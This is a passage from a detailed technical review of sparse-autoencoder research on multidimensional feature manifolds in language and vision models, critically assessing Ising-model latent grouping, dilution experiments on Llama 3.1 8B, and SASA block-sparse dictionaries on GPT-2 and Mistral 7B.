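The theorem shows what would be sufficient for capture, but finding out what real SAEs do takes experiments.

### A test on 48 artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first used synthetic data built from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They placed each of the 48 manifolds in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled them to the same average size so that the larger ones wouldn't dominate the loss. Each of the two million training activations was a sum of points from a few manifolds.

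They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. The test set had another million activations, each containing exactly four manifolds.

To measure capture, they used restricted variance explained. For a given manifold, they took the test activations that contained it, together with its true contribution m to each one. They picked n latents one at a time, always choosing the decoder direction that explained the most of what the earlier picks had left over. They then set all the other latents to zero and compared the resulting reconstruction m̂ with m:

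R²(n) = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average contribution and the sums run over the test activations. A score near 1 when n equals the number of dimensions the manifold occupies indicates capture.

SAEs captured the manifolds best with an intermediate number of active latents. SAEs with very few active latents used the same ones for different manifolds, while those with many spread each manifold over more latents than it needed. The groups of latents were easiest to separate at about 8 to 16 active latents. That range makes sense because each shape occupies about 2.6 dimensions on average, so four occupy about ten.

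A language model is a harder case than this test, in which the 48 manifolds needed about 126 dimensions in total and could just fit in the 128-dimensional space without overlap. The dictionary also had more than ten latents for each manifold. However, the test may have made tiling more likely than it is in practice, because its circles and spheres each had a fixed radius. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, toy SAEs stopped tiling when the data also varied in strength.

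### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran prompts about nine concepts through Llama 3.1 8B and took the activation of the last token at layer 19. The activations for days formed a circle, those for years a helix, those for colours a bowl-shaped surface and those for geographical locations a tree. Bhalla and colleagues describe the other five concepts (temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political leaning) as lines or one-dimensional scales.

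They trained 25 SAEs of five designs on the residual stream at that layer, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The designs were ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Each had an L0 of 64, 128 or 256, except those with the L1 design, which has no fixed L0 target.

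Restricted variance explained, averaged over manifolds and SAEs, kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. If an SAE had captured the weekday circle, two or three latents would have brought the score close to its final level. A late plateau means the later latents represent parts of the manifold that the earlier ones don't.

This rules out capture by a compact set, but shattering could also produce a late plateau, because if each day of the week has its own latent, all seven are necessary. The evidence for dilution is that the latents overlap. On the years manifold, each latent's activation rises and falls smoothly over a range of years, and several latents are active for the same years.

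Redundant tiles account for only part of this overlap. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of the year, which fire once every ten years, and others for the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 fires at about 20 separate places on a manifold of 199 years, rather than in one region. These SAEs split the year into two simpler concepts, which may be a reasonable description of how the model represents it.

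Weekdays look closer to shattering. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the weekday circle and coloured each by the latent that fired most strongly. The latents divided the space into regions for individual days, by angle in TopK SAEs and along flat boundaries in L1 SAEs. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every SAE design is built on assumptions about how concepts are arranged, which affect what it can detect.

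### How firm the diagnosis of dilution is

Some aspects of the test probably delay the plateau. Because latents can't be negative, even an efficient SAE may need a few more latents than dimensions. The rule for picking latents could also contribute. Suppose seven latents shatter the weekday circle. Two of them are enough to span the plane, so after two picks almost nothing remains to explain, and the rule barely favors the other five weekday latents over unrelated ones. The score would then rise slowly even though seven latents are enough.

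The weekday prompts also name a time of day, and Gupta and colleagues found that the same model represents the time mostly outside the weekday plane. If the score counts all the variation between prompts, an SAE needs additional latents for the time. The published average also covers all nine concepts, so it doesn't measure how well the SAEs did on circles alone. If the five scales among those concepts really are straight lines, they are not multidimensional features by Engels and colleagues' definition.

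The choice of SAEs also affects the results. In their main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, which 16 of the 25 did. Several sparser SAEs missed the cut-off by less than one percentage point. Among the 14 that passed and had a set L0, six had an L0 of 256 and only three had an L0 of 64, so the average is weighted towards dense SAEs. In the artificial test, dense SAEs were the ones that diluted manifolds.

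A score of 85% may also make an SAE look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that one direction held 97% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% when the first position in each text was left out. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which can hide large errors elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues' scores are too low for a single direction to have held 97% of the variance in their data. But if one direction held half the variance, a score of 85% would mean that the SAE explained only about 70% of the remaining variance.

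The evidence against compact capture is good because it covers five designs and two widths. The evidence that dilution is normal in SAEs is weaker, especially for weekdays and sparse dictionaries.

### Grouping latents with an Ising model

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, a searcher has to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets. It assigns a probability to each pattern of active and inactive latents:

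p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The method has four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the SAE and record only whether each latent fires, setting sᵢ to +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Fit the fields hᵢ and the couplings Jᵢⱼ. A field accounts for how often a latent fires in general. A coupling measures how much two latents depend on each other once the state of every other latent is known.
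3. Use the absolute values of the couplings as the links of a network, and divide it into communities, which are sets of latents with strong links to one another. Bhalla and colleagues use a standard algorithm called Louvain.
4. Run PCA on each community's activations and keep the community if a few components account for most of the variation.

The fields prevent a latent that fires on nearly everything from appearing related to every other latent. The couplings remove indirect links. For example, a weekday latent and a place-name latent may often fire together only because both are common in news reports. If a third latent responds to news reports, it accounts for the association, and the direct coupling falls towards zero.

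Using the absolute values of couplings makes it possible to group latents that don't fire together. In a shattered weekday circle, the Tuesday and Wednesday latents never fire on the same token, so their coupling is negative, but it still counts as a link. In theory, the signs of the couplings within a community also indicate the regime, since they should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

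In practice, the signs depend on the text used. Three latents spaced evenly around a circle fire in pairs, with each latent active on two-thirds of the circle and each pair on one-third. On weekday tokens alone, a pair therefore fires together less often than expected by chance (3/9 instead of 4/9). On ordinary text, where most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays, the same pair fires together far more often than chance.

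Negative couplings between rare latents are also hard to estimate. If the Tuesday and Wednesday latents each fire on one token in a thousand, they would fire together by chance only once in a million tokens. Showing that they fire together less often than that would take several million tokens.

The fit takes a lot of compute for large dictionaries. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and one with 262k has about 34 billion. Using ready-made weights doesn't reduce the compute needed.

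Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. Capture and shattering should both produce clear communities, but dilution should not, because its positive and negative couplings don't form a consistent pattern. The PCA step is partly meant to compensate for this. If they are right that real SAEs dilute manifolds, the method has to work in the case it is least suited to.

A search should also leave out the first token of each text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 62 latents that fire almost exclusively at that position and together reconstruct the single dominant direction. A method that looks for latents that fire together could easily mistake them for a manifold.

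### The comparison with four other measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures of similarity. For each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), they used the known labels to select the top three latents. A good measure would separate these latents into three groups.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | The directions of the two latents | Didn't recover the groups |
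| Pearson correlation | Whether the two activations rise and fall together | Didn't recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | How often the two fire together, relative to chance | Neither among the clearest nor named as a failure |
| Conditional co-activation | How likely one is to fire when the other does | Among the two clearest |
| Ising coupling | Whether the two depend on each other, given all the other latents | Among the two clearest |

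They conclude that which latents belong to a manifold depends on which ones fire together, not on their directions. There is good reason to expect this, because latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and Suvorikova and colleagues showed that latents can match in direction without firing together.

But the comparison is very small. It covers nine latents, which make 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are within the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues judged the result by how clearly the groups stood out in a plot. The choice of latents may also have biased the comparison against decoder similarity. If they chose latents by the same rule as in the capture test, each new latent had to explain what the earlier ones had not, which favours latents that point in different directions. Decoder similarity would then probably fail to group them, because it depends on latents pointing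 in similar directions.

Decoder similarity found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, so there is no reason to abandon it. Conditional co-activation is a sensible second measure to try, because it did about as well as the Ising model here and requires only counting. However, it can't group shattered latents, because these never fire together.

Results from other kinds of model also suggest that joint firing is useful, though they don't support the Ising model specifically. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that decoder directions in SAEs for single-cell biology models were almost perpendicular on average, and mapped groups of latents by joint firing instead.

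*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) got useful groups from Pearson correlation by recording only whether each latent fired. Linking latents with a correlation above 0.35 gave four clusters, two for turns and two for driving straight at low and high speed. Bhalla and colleagues correlated activation strengths, which may explain their poorer result, because where two latents overlap on a manifold, one often weakens as the other strengthens.

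The driving result also shows a limit of methods that look only for positive links between latents. Speed is continuous, but slow and fast driving ended up in separate clusters. Latents at opposite ends of a scale rarely fire together, so these methods can split a manifold across separate clusters.

### What the unsupervised search found

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising method without labels on one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64. It recovered temperature, colours and political leaning, three of the nine known concepts, as separate communities. They do not name the weekday circle among the recovered concepts.

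Bhalla and colleagues' search also found a manifold they hadn't known about, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as how large or imprecise a measurement error is. This is promising because it shows that the method can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. But the plotted shape doesn't show that the model uses the manifold, whereas interventions did show that Mistral uses its weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues also don't report how many communities had no clear shape, so a searcher can't estimate how many false leads to expect.

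Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of displaying a known manifold from its top three latents, and their finding applies to any released dictionary. They got the most faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the subspace that the latents' decoder directions span, which uses the latents only to locate the subspace. Engels and colleagues had rebuilt activations from the latents in a cluster, which leaves gaps wherever none of those latents fires. Making both plots takes almost no extra work, though the projection also keeps anything else the model represents in that subspace.

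### Applying the result to Gemma Scope

Bhalla and colleagues trained their own SAEs even though Goodfire had released one for the same model and layer, with an L0 of 91, in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). They couldn't have tested how the result depends on sparsity or design with a single dictionary, so a study of this kind needed new training.

Their conclusions therefore apply to Gemma Scope only by inference. The five SAE designs they tested include both JumpReLU and Matryoshka, so design is not a large obstacle. Width is not a large obstacle for the narrower dictionaries either, because the 16k-wide SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have about seven latents per activation dimension, close to the 8 or 16 in their SAEs. The 65k-wide ones have 28, above the range they tested.

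L0 matters more. The Llama experiments used SAEs with an L0 of 64 to 256. The Gemma Scope SAE that Li and colleagues searched had an L0 of 41, and Gemma Scope 2 has targets of 10 and 100 at every layer. If the artificial test is a good guide, the sparser Gemma dictionaries should dilute manifolds less and shatter them more. An SAE with an L0 of 10 may well have one latent per weekday. But the best L0 depends on how many dimensions a typical token uses, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

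Gemma Scope's SAEs were also trained on different text, a private dataset resembling Gemma's own training data, and on 8 to 32 times as many tokens. It isn't clear whether longer training would make latents less redundant or only divide each manifold more neatly. Reconstruction scores for the suites need the same caution as those for Llama, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the error in Gemma Scope 2 roughly doubles when the dominant direction is excluded.

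A comparison by Bhalla and colleagues makes the inference more plausible. They matched latents between their own SAEs and found only weak agreement in decoder directions and in firing on random text, but strong agreement when they limited the comparison to inputs from one manifold. This fits their view that different tilings can represent the same manifold, and suggests that a searcher could find the same shape in more than one dictionary. However, all of these SAEs shared a model, a layer and a corpus.

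Bhalla and colleagues call post-hoc grouping the best tool available but consider it unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several concepts blur the patterns of joint firing, and the quality of the tiling limits the quality of the groups. Goodfire also says SAEs fragment manifolds more than they lose them, in a post that presents the team's later block dictionaries as a better method.

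If an SAE splits the weekday circle across several latents, a group that already knows which concept it wants can find the pieces with labelled prompts. Had the SAE discarded the circle, clustering could not recover it, and the group would have to train a new dictionary. Labelled prompts could also test the inference to Gemma Scope directly. Running the 420 weekday prompts through SAEs with different L0 values at one layer would show how many latents the circle uses in each, and would require no training.

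## Block-sparse dictionaries trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

A researcher can train a dictionary whose directions come in blocks from the start, rather than group latents after training. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) do this for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B with a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). They trained it at layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 8 of Mistral, where Engels and colleagues had found circles. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a later revision replaced many of its experiments.

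### When too few latents can fire

Dalili and Mahdavi first work out how many directions a dictionary needs to reconstruct every value of one feature. Suppose the values fill part of a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary can use at most k directions for any one value. If k is smaller than d, reconstructing every value to within an error of ε takes at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

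directions, where C depends on d, k and how much of the sphere the feature fills. Once k reaches d, only d directions are necessary, and the error is zero.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat slice of the subspace, and only a thin band of the sphere lies within ε of that slice. The bands get thinner as ε shrinks, so covering the feature takes more of them.

For a circle, d is 2. If one latent fires at a time and the allowed error is 10% of the radius, each latent covers an arc of about 11.5°, so an ordinary SAE needs 32 latents to cover the circle. It would need 16 if activations could be negative, as the theorem allows. Halving the allowed error roughly doubles the number of latents for a circle, but multiplies the bound by 32 for a six-dimensional feature.

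The bound applies only if the feature's values fill a continuous patch. If weekdays are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues argue, seven directions can reconstruct them perfectly. An SAE with 60 active latents can also use two or three of them on one plane, and then the bound no longer implies that it must split the feature.

In an experiment with artificial activations, the number of active latents strongly affected how a TopK SAE represented 16-dimensional features. Each activation was the sum of four out of 256 features, which had between one and 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents, the SAE used 8.1 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one, or about two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it still used about eight for a four-dimensional feature, but it used 647 for a 16-dimensional one and explained only 47% of the variance in that feature's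 subspace.

Two latents per dimension would be consistent with the pairs of opposite directions that Michaud and colleagues saw in their toy SAEs. Clustering by decoder direction misses such pairs.

With the same number of active values, SASA captured a 16-dimensional feature in 1.2 blocks of width 16, or 2.1 blocks of width 8. But with blocks of width 8, it explained less of the variance than TopK for some features (91.6% versus 99.6% for one-dimensional features, and 84.1% versus 94.3% for 12-dimensional ones).

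### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

The second argument is about which dictionary training prefers. It assumes the L1 loss,

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where h is the model's activation, D holds the decoder directions and a holds the latents' activations. Suppose D already contains d perpendicular directions that span the feature. The penalty makes it worthwhile to set each activation slightly too low, by λ, so the reconstruction falls short by λ along every axis. The total error has length λ√d.

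A new latent whose direction lies between the axes can reduce this error. If its direction has coordinates c along the axes, its overlap with the error is λ‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. This sum is greater than 1 for any unit direction that isn't on an axis, so the overlap exceeds λ, the penalty per unit of activation, and using the new latent lowers the loss. In a plane, a diagonal direction has ‖c‖₁ = √2 and lowers the loss by at least 0.086λ² on each point in its quadrant where both original latents are active.

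Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary that contains the perpendicular directions and some spare copies of them. Turning one copy even slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so the loss pushes training away from the compact solution. The proof covers one feature at a time, assumes the best possible activations for each input, and doesn't show how many directions training will eventually use.

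This argument does not cover TopK training, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. TopK limits how many latents fire but doesn't penalize the size of their activations, so there is no shortfall for an extra direction to correct. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 don't use an L1 penalty either. The proof therefore applies to the older SAEs that Engels and colleagues searched, but to none of the three newer suites. It also can't explain most of the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found, because only one of their five designs used an L1 penalty.

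### How SASA chooses blocks

SASA has K blocks of r directions each, so its width is K × r. It processes an activation in three steps:

1. The encoder computes r numbers for each block.
2. SASA measures each block's strength as the length of its vector of r numbers, keeps the s strongest blocks and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

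All r numbers in an active block pass through unchanged, including negative ones, so a block can represent a whole plane with two directions instead of three.

The training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖_*

where ĥ is the reconstruction and the matrix DₖEₖ turns an activation into block k's contribution. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. Penalizing this sum pushes unneeded directions towards zero, so a block of width six can in principle use just two dimensions for a circle. A further loss trains numbers that have stopped being active.

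The penalty doesn't reliably reveal a feature's dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on artificial features with one to eight dimensions, using blocks of width 10. They counted how many of a block's singular values were needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the average count from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of one. For eight-dimensional features, it lowered the count from 8.1 to 7.9. A count of four is therefore not enough to conclude that a block's feature is multidimensional.

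### When one block recovers the whole feature

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's loss favours keeping a feature in one piece. The theorem assumes that the data contain only one feature, spread evenly over a full sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. Blocks must have at least d directions, only one block can be active at a time, and the penalty must be positive but not too large. Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses a single block for the entire feature. That block's matrix is

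W = (1 − λd/2t²) P

where P projects onto the feature's subspace. In other words, the block reconstructs the feature correctly except for making it slightly too small.

The nuclear norm discourages splitting because it penalizes a block's weights no matter how rarely the block is active. Any sizeable patch of the sphere spans all d dimensions, so two blocks that share the feature each need weights for the full subspace. The dictionary then incurs the penalty for that subspace twice without improving reconstruction.

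Real activations contain many features at once, a case Dalili and Mahdavi leave to future work. The theorem also doesn't rule out the opposite fault, in which one block combines several features. If two features occupy perpendicular planes, a block of width six can hold both, and its nuclear norm equals the total for two separate blocks. When both features are present, the combined block also counts as only one of the s active blocks. SASA's loss therefore favors merging features that often occur together.

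Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that blocks need fewer training examples, which would matter because running the language model takes most of the training time. Their bounds don't establish this for a circle. In Mistral's 4,096-dimensional space, about 615,000 examples are enough to estimate the circle's plane with 10% error and 95% confidence. An ordinary SAE with 16 directions needs at least 86 examples for each direction to receive one. These numbers are little help in judging which method learns a circle faster, because the first is enough for good recovery and the second is only the minimum for training to begin. The theoretical advantage appears in higher dimensions, where the number of directions in an ordinary SAE grows exponentially.

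### The matched comparison on GPT-2

The main experiment compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions, and the researchers trained it on 300 million tokens using three random seeds. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token. The resulting 120 active coefficients matched the L0 of the ordinary SAEs.

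Two of the tests measure absorption, one on first letters and the other on ten families of related words. The mean score measures how much of a concept's signal comes from other latents when its main latents supply too little. The full score counts cases in which the main latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40% of the signal. The last test is to identify which member of a family is present, such as which weekday.

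| Measure | SASA | Three ordinary SAEs | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% | Higher |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% | Higher |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 11.3% | 21.7–37.5% | Lower |
| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4–35.0% | Lower |
| Concept-family absorption, mean | 23.9% | 46.4–55.2% | Lower |
| Concept-family absorption, full | 10.9% | 25.0–29.6% | Lower |
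| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | At most 68.9% | Higher |

SASA does better on absorption and predicting members but worse on reconstruction and interpretability. It falls short of a perfect reconstruction score by three to four times as much as the others, so the gap is larger than it looks. One likely reason is that an active block always uses six numbers, even for a feature that needs only one. In a set of smaller dictionaries, narrower blocks preserved the model's predictions better.

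In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent or block and predicts from the description where it will be active. A block that responds to many time expressions is probably harder to describe than a latent for "Tuesday", so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the block is less useful. But a lower score could also mean that some blocks combine unrelated features. SASA does give a person examining a token less to read, with only 20 active blocks compared with 120 latents.

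SASA and the ordinary SAEs also differed in ways other than grouping. SASA was trained on normalized model activations with learning-rate warmup, while the ordinary SAEs had neither. SASA's feature activations can also be negative, whereas TopK and JumpReLU SAEs require non-negative ones, a restriction that *AbsTopK* (2025) seeks to remove. An ordinary SAE with signed feature activations and the same training setup would show how much of SASA's advantage comes from the blocks.

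### How far the absorption results generalize

The first-letter results depend heavily on the settings. The table below gives mean absorption for SASA, then for the best of the three ordinary SAEs at the same width and L0.

| Test | Width | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | 12,288 | 15.9% / 11.0% | 15.1% / 13.8% | 14.8% / 15.4% |
| First letters | 24,576 | 10.7% / 9.1% | 11.3% / 21.7% | 21.5% / 23.1% |
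| First letters | 49,152 | 15.6% / 10.6% | 16.6% / 13.2% | 14.0% / 19.3% |
| Concept families | 12,288 | 5.5% / 43.4% | 25.5% / 49.7% | 36.6% / 59.1% |
| Concept families | 24,576 | 5.5% / 32.0% | 23.9% / 46.4% | 45.7% / 54.3% |
| Concept families | 49,152 | 13.7% / 29.1% | 31.5% / 49.6% | 58.1% / 58.6% |

On first letters, SASA beats the best ordinary SAE in only four of the nine settings. The main comparison, at a width of 24,576 and an L0 of 120, is the most favourable to SASA. TopK had 21.7% absorption there but only about 13–14% in the narrower and wider dictionaries.

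SASA did better on full first-letter absorption, with the lowest score in eight of nine settings. However, this test evaluates each number in a block separately and counts full absorption only when the main ones are virtually zero. In an active block, none of the six numbers is likely to be exactly zero, so a number that contributes almost nothing still counts as active. This makes full absorption harder to detect in SASA.

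The results for concept families are more consistent, but the test compares a whole SASA block with a single latent. A larger unit should miss fewer family members because it has more directions. In the smallest dictionaries at an L0 of 120, SASA's absorption fell from 51.4% with blocks of width two to 5.1% with width eight, compared with 49.7% for the best ordinary SAE. Grouping an ordinary SAE's latents might also reduce its absorption, but Dalili and Mahdavi didn't try this.

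Some baseline scores are also surprising. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) says Matryoshka SAEs are known to reduce absorption, but the one tested here had the worst first-letter score in the main comparison. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from the public benchmark SAEBench that absorption is high when L0 is low. But in these experiments, the Matryoshka SAE's mean first-letter absorption rose from 17.9% at an L0 of 60 to 52.1% at 240.

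This may be partly because the mean score counts signal from other latents even when the main one is still active. With more latents active, more of them can share a concept, which is closer to dilution than to absorption. But the Matryoshka SAE's full absorption also rose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The scores also depend on the details of the test. The published Mistral SAE had a mean first-letter absorption of 24.0% in the paper's first version and 66.1% in the revision. A group that wants to know whether SASA would reduce absorption in its own model should run the same test on both dictionaries rather than compare scores from different papers.

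### Predicting which member of a family is present

The test of identifying family members is the most relevant to multidimensional features, because a useful weekday block should distinguish Tuesday from Friday. For each concept family, Dalili and Mahdavi ranked blocks and latents by how well they detected the family as a whole. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the member from either one SASA block or up to six latents.

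This selection rule puts ordinary SAEs at a serious disadvantage because it requires a latent to fire on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" normally fires on about a seventh of weekday examples, so the rule excludes it even though it identifies Tuesday perfectly. The rule would also exclude the many single-month latents in an ordinary SAE at this layer of GPT-2.

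The rule appears to have affected the results. At a width of 12,288 and an L0 of 30, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the scores of any of the three ordinary SAEs, which suggests that few families had more than six eligible latents.

The higher limit did help in the main comparison, where BatchTopK rose from 68.9% to 86.7%, slightly above the 86.2% that SASA achieved with one block. SASA rose to 94.8% when allowed four blocks, so it was still about eight points ahead at equal size, down from 17. A fairer baseline would give the classifier a whole cluster of latents, including those for individual members.

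The test still shows that one SASA block often contains enough information to identify a family member, so a researcher who finds the right block doesn't have to piece that information together. But the test doesn't show that an ordinary SAE lacks this information or that a good clustering method would fail to collect it.

### Comparisons with the published SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared SASA with the SAEs that Engels and colleagues had searched. The CE and KL scores measure how well the reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions when they replace its activations, with 100% meaning no degradation.

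| | GPT-2 SAE | GPT-2 SASA | Mistral SAE | Mistral SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 24,576 | 12,288 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| L0 | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| KL score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| CE score | 98.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Explained variance | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |

On Mistral 7B, SASA reconstructs better than the published SAEs with half the width, half the training tokens and far fewer active numbers. Much of this advantage probably comes from the published SAEs' older L1 design, which often reconstructs less well than TopK. On GPT-2, a TopK SAE with the same width and L0 as SASA had a CE score of 99.2%, against 97.3% for SASA, when both trained on 300 million tokens.

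On GPT-2, SASA doesn't seem to need many tokens to reach its limit. Its CE score at this width and L0 was 97.1% after 150 million tokens and 97.3% in the runs with 300 million. The ordinary SAEs might level off just as early, so this isn't evidence that SASA learns faster than them.

### Steering months and weekdays

The steering experiments test whether Mistral uses what SASA's blocks represent. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the blocks that best detected month names and weekday names. They wrote prompts that repeat a sentence up to the name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They measured the total probability that the model assigns to all month names or all weekday names as the next word.

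In one experiment, they replaced the first name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution from real names at that position. In the other, they kept the name and removed the part of the activation that lies in the block's eight-dimensional subspace. For the additions in the table, the added vector is twice its normal size.

| Intervention | Probability of any month | Probability of any weekday |
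|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noun, no steering | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the selected block's vector | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Add a vector from the next-best block | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Add a random vector | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Real name, no steering | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected block's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the next-best block's subspace | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |

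These effects are large and specific. Even at its normal size, the vector raised the probability to 34.6% for months and 52.0% for weekdays. In sentences written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of months from 0.6% to 56.8%. The weak results for the next-best blocks suggest that SASA concentrated much of each concept in a single block.

However, the experiments don't test whether the block contains a circle. Averaging the contributions from all the names gives one direction that means roughly "month" or "weekday", and differences between Monday and Friday largely cancel out. The measure also treats all weekdays as equally correct. A one-dimensional feature that separates weekdays from other words could produce the same result.

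Engels and colleagues moved activations from one day's position to another's, which was more informative about geometry. A similar test in SASA's weekday block would show whether Mistral uses the block's dimensions to distinguish the days. The control blocks and random vectors don't show how well an ordinary latent or a cluster would steer the model.

### What the blocks contain

Dalili and Mahdavi also examined several individual blocks. Block 1473 in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, seasons and years. Its five strongest examples all contain the name of a weekday, so weekdays appear to dominate. The block could represent one broad feature for time, or several smaller features that SASA merged because they often appear together. In Mistral, SASA's best block for months was different from its best block for weekdays.

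A plot shows the months from block 1473 in a circle, but it is weak evidence that the block represents them that way. Dalili and Mahdavi made the plot by averaging the block's six numbers for each month and fitting a linear map that moved the averages towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With only 12 months and six numbers for each, such a map would explain just over half of the variation in the target positions even if the inputs were random. Engels and colleagues' circles are more convincing because they used PCA, which doesn't use the order of the months.

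Other blocks contain recognisable categories but show no obvious circle. Block 1570 in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, with cities and countries in different parts of the block's space. Block 1711 in GPT-2 responds to sports, championships and awards, which form three groups. These blocks would count as irreducible under Engels and colleagues' definition only if tests showed that they aren't mixtures of simpler features.

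Hindupur and colleagues' argument about the assumptions built into SAE designs also applies to SASA. SASA assumes that features fit in blocks of a fixed width, so it will return blocks whether or not the model's features are multidimensional. Researchers still have to decide which blocks are worth studying and what the axes within them mean. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that interpreting the axes often relies on manual inspection. They found the time and geography blocks using lists of known words, so these examples don't show how easily someone could discover an unknown concept.

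### Whether training beats careful grouping

Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of the published SAEs, with methods much like those of Engels and colleagues, but used the clusters only to measure redundancy. In the median cluster, the number of latents was 2.18 times the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance for GPT-2, and 1.67 times for Mistral. The appendices do not compare SASA with clusters of ordinary latents.

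Those ratios suggest some redundancy, but not the tens or hundreds of latents that ordinary SAEs used in the paper's artificial examples. Even perpendicular directions would give a ratio of about 1.25, because the measure ignores a fifth of the variance. An SAE also needs extra latents to represent negative values. The ratios therefore give little reason to think most clusters in these SAEs are too fragmented to use.

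The experiments support training SASA for someone who wants a single unit that follows a whole family of concepts and can accept worse reconstruction. They don't show that SASA finds multidimensional features better than clustering an ordinary SAE's latents does. Testing that would require a good clustering method, such as one based on joint firing, and a comparison of clusters and blocks with the same number of dimensions.

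Mistral's layer 8 would be a good place to start, because the ordinary SAE is public and its weekday cluster already passes an intervention test. Researchers could move an activation from Monday to Friday within the cluster's subspace, do the same within SASA's weekday block, and compare how often the model changes its answer to match. Repeating the test with several seeds would show whether SASA finds the same subspace each time. The appendices use different seeds to estimate uncertainty in the scores, but not to check whether individual blocks reappear.

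## Block-sparse dictionaries trained on vision models

Vision models are good for testing blocks because researchers can set a visual concept to any value. For example, they can rotate a curve through 360° or move a virtual sun, then check whether a single block captures the change. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on dictionaries for InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and DINOv3, a model that learned to represent images without labels. The paper calls these dictionaries block-sparse featurizers, and Goodfire presents them as a better method than SAEs.

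### Why a sum of manifolds favours blocks

Fel and colleagues start from the sum-of-manifolds model that Bhalla and colleagues applied to Llama. They add the assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. This is stricter than assuming that the manifold itself has few dimensions, because a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions.

A dictionary then has to determine which manifolds are present and where on each one the activation lies. Only a few manifolds are present at once, so few blocks should be active. But a point on a circle usually has two nonzero coordinates, so a penalty on the coordinates inside an active block would only distort the point's position.

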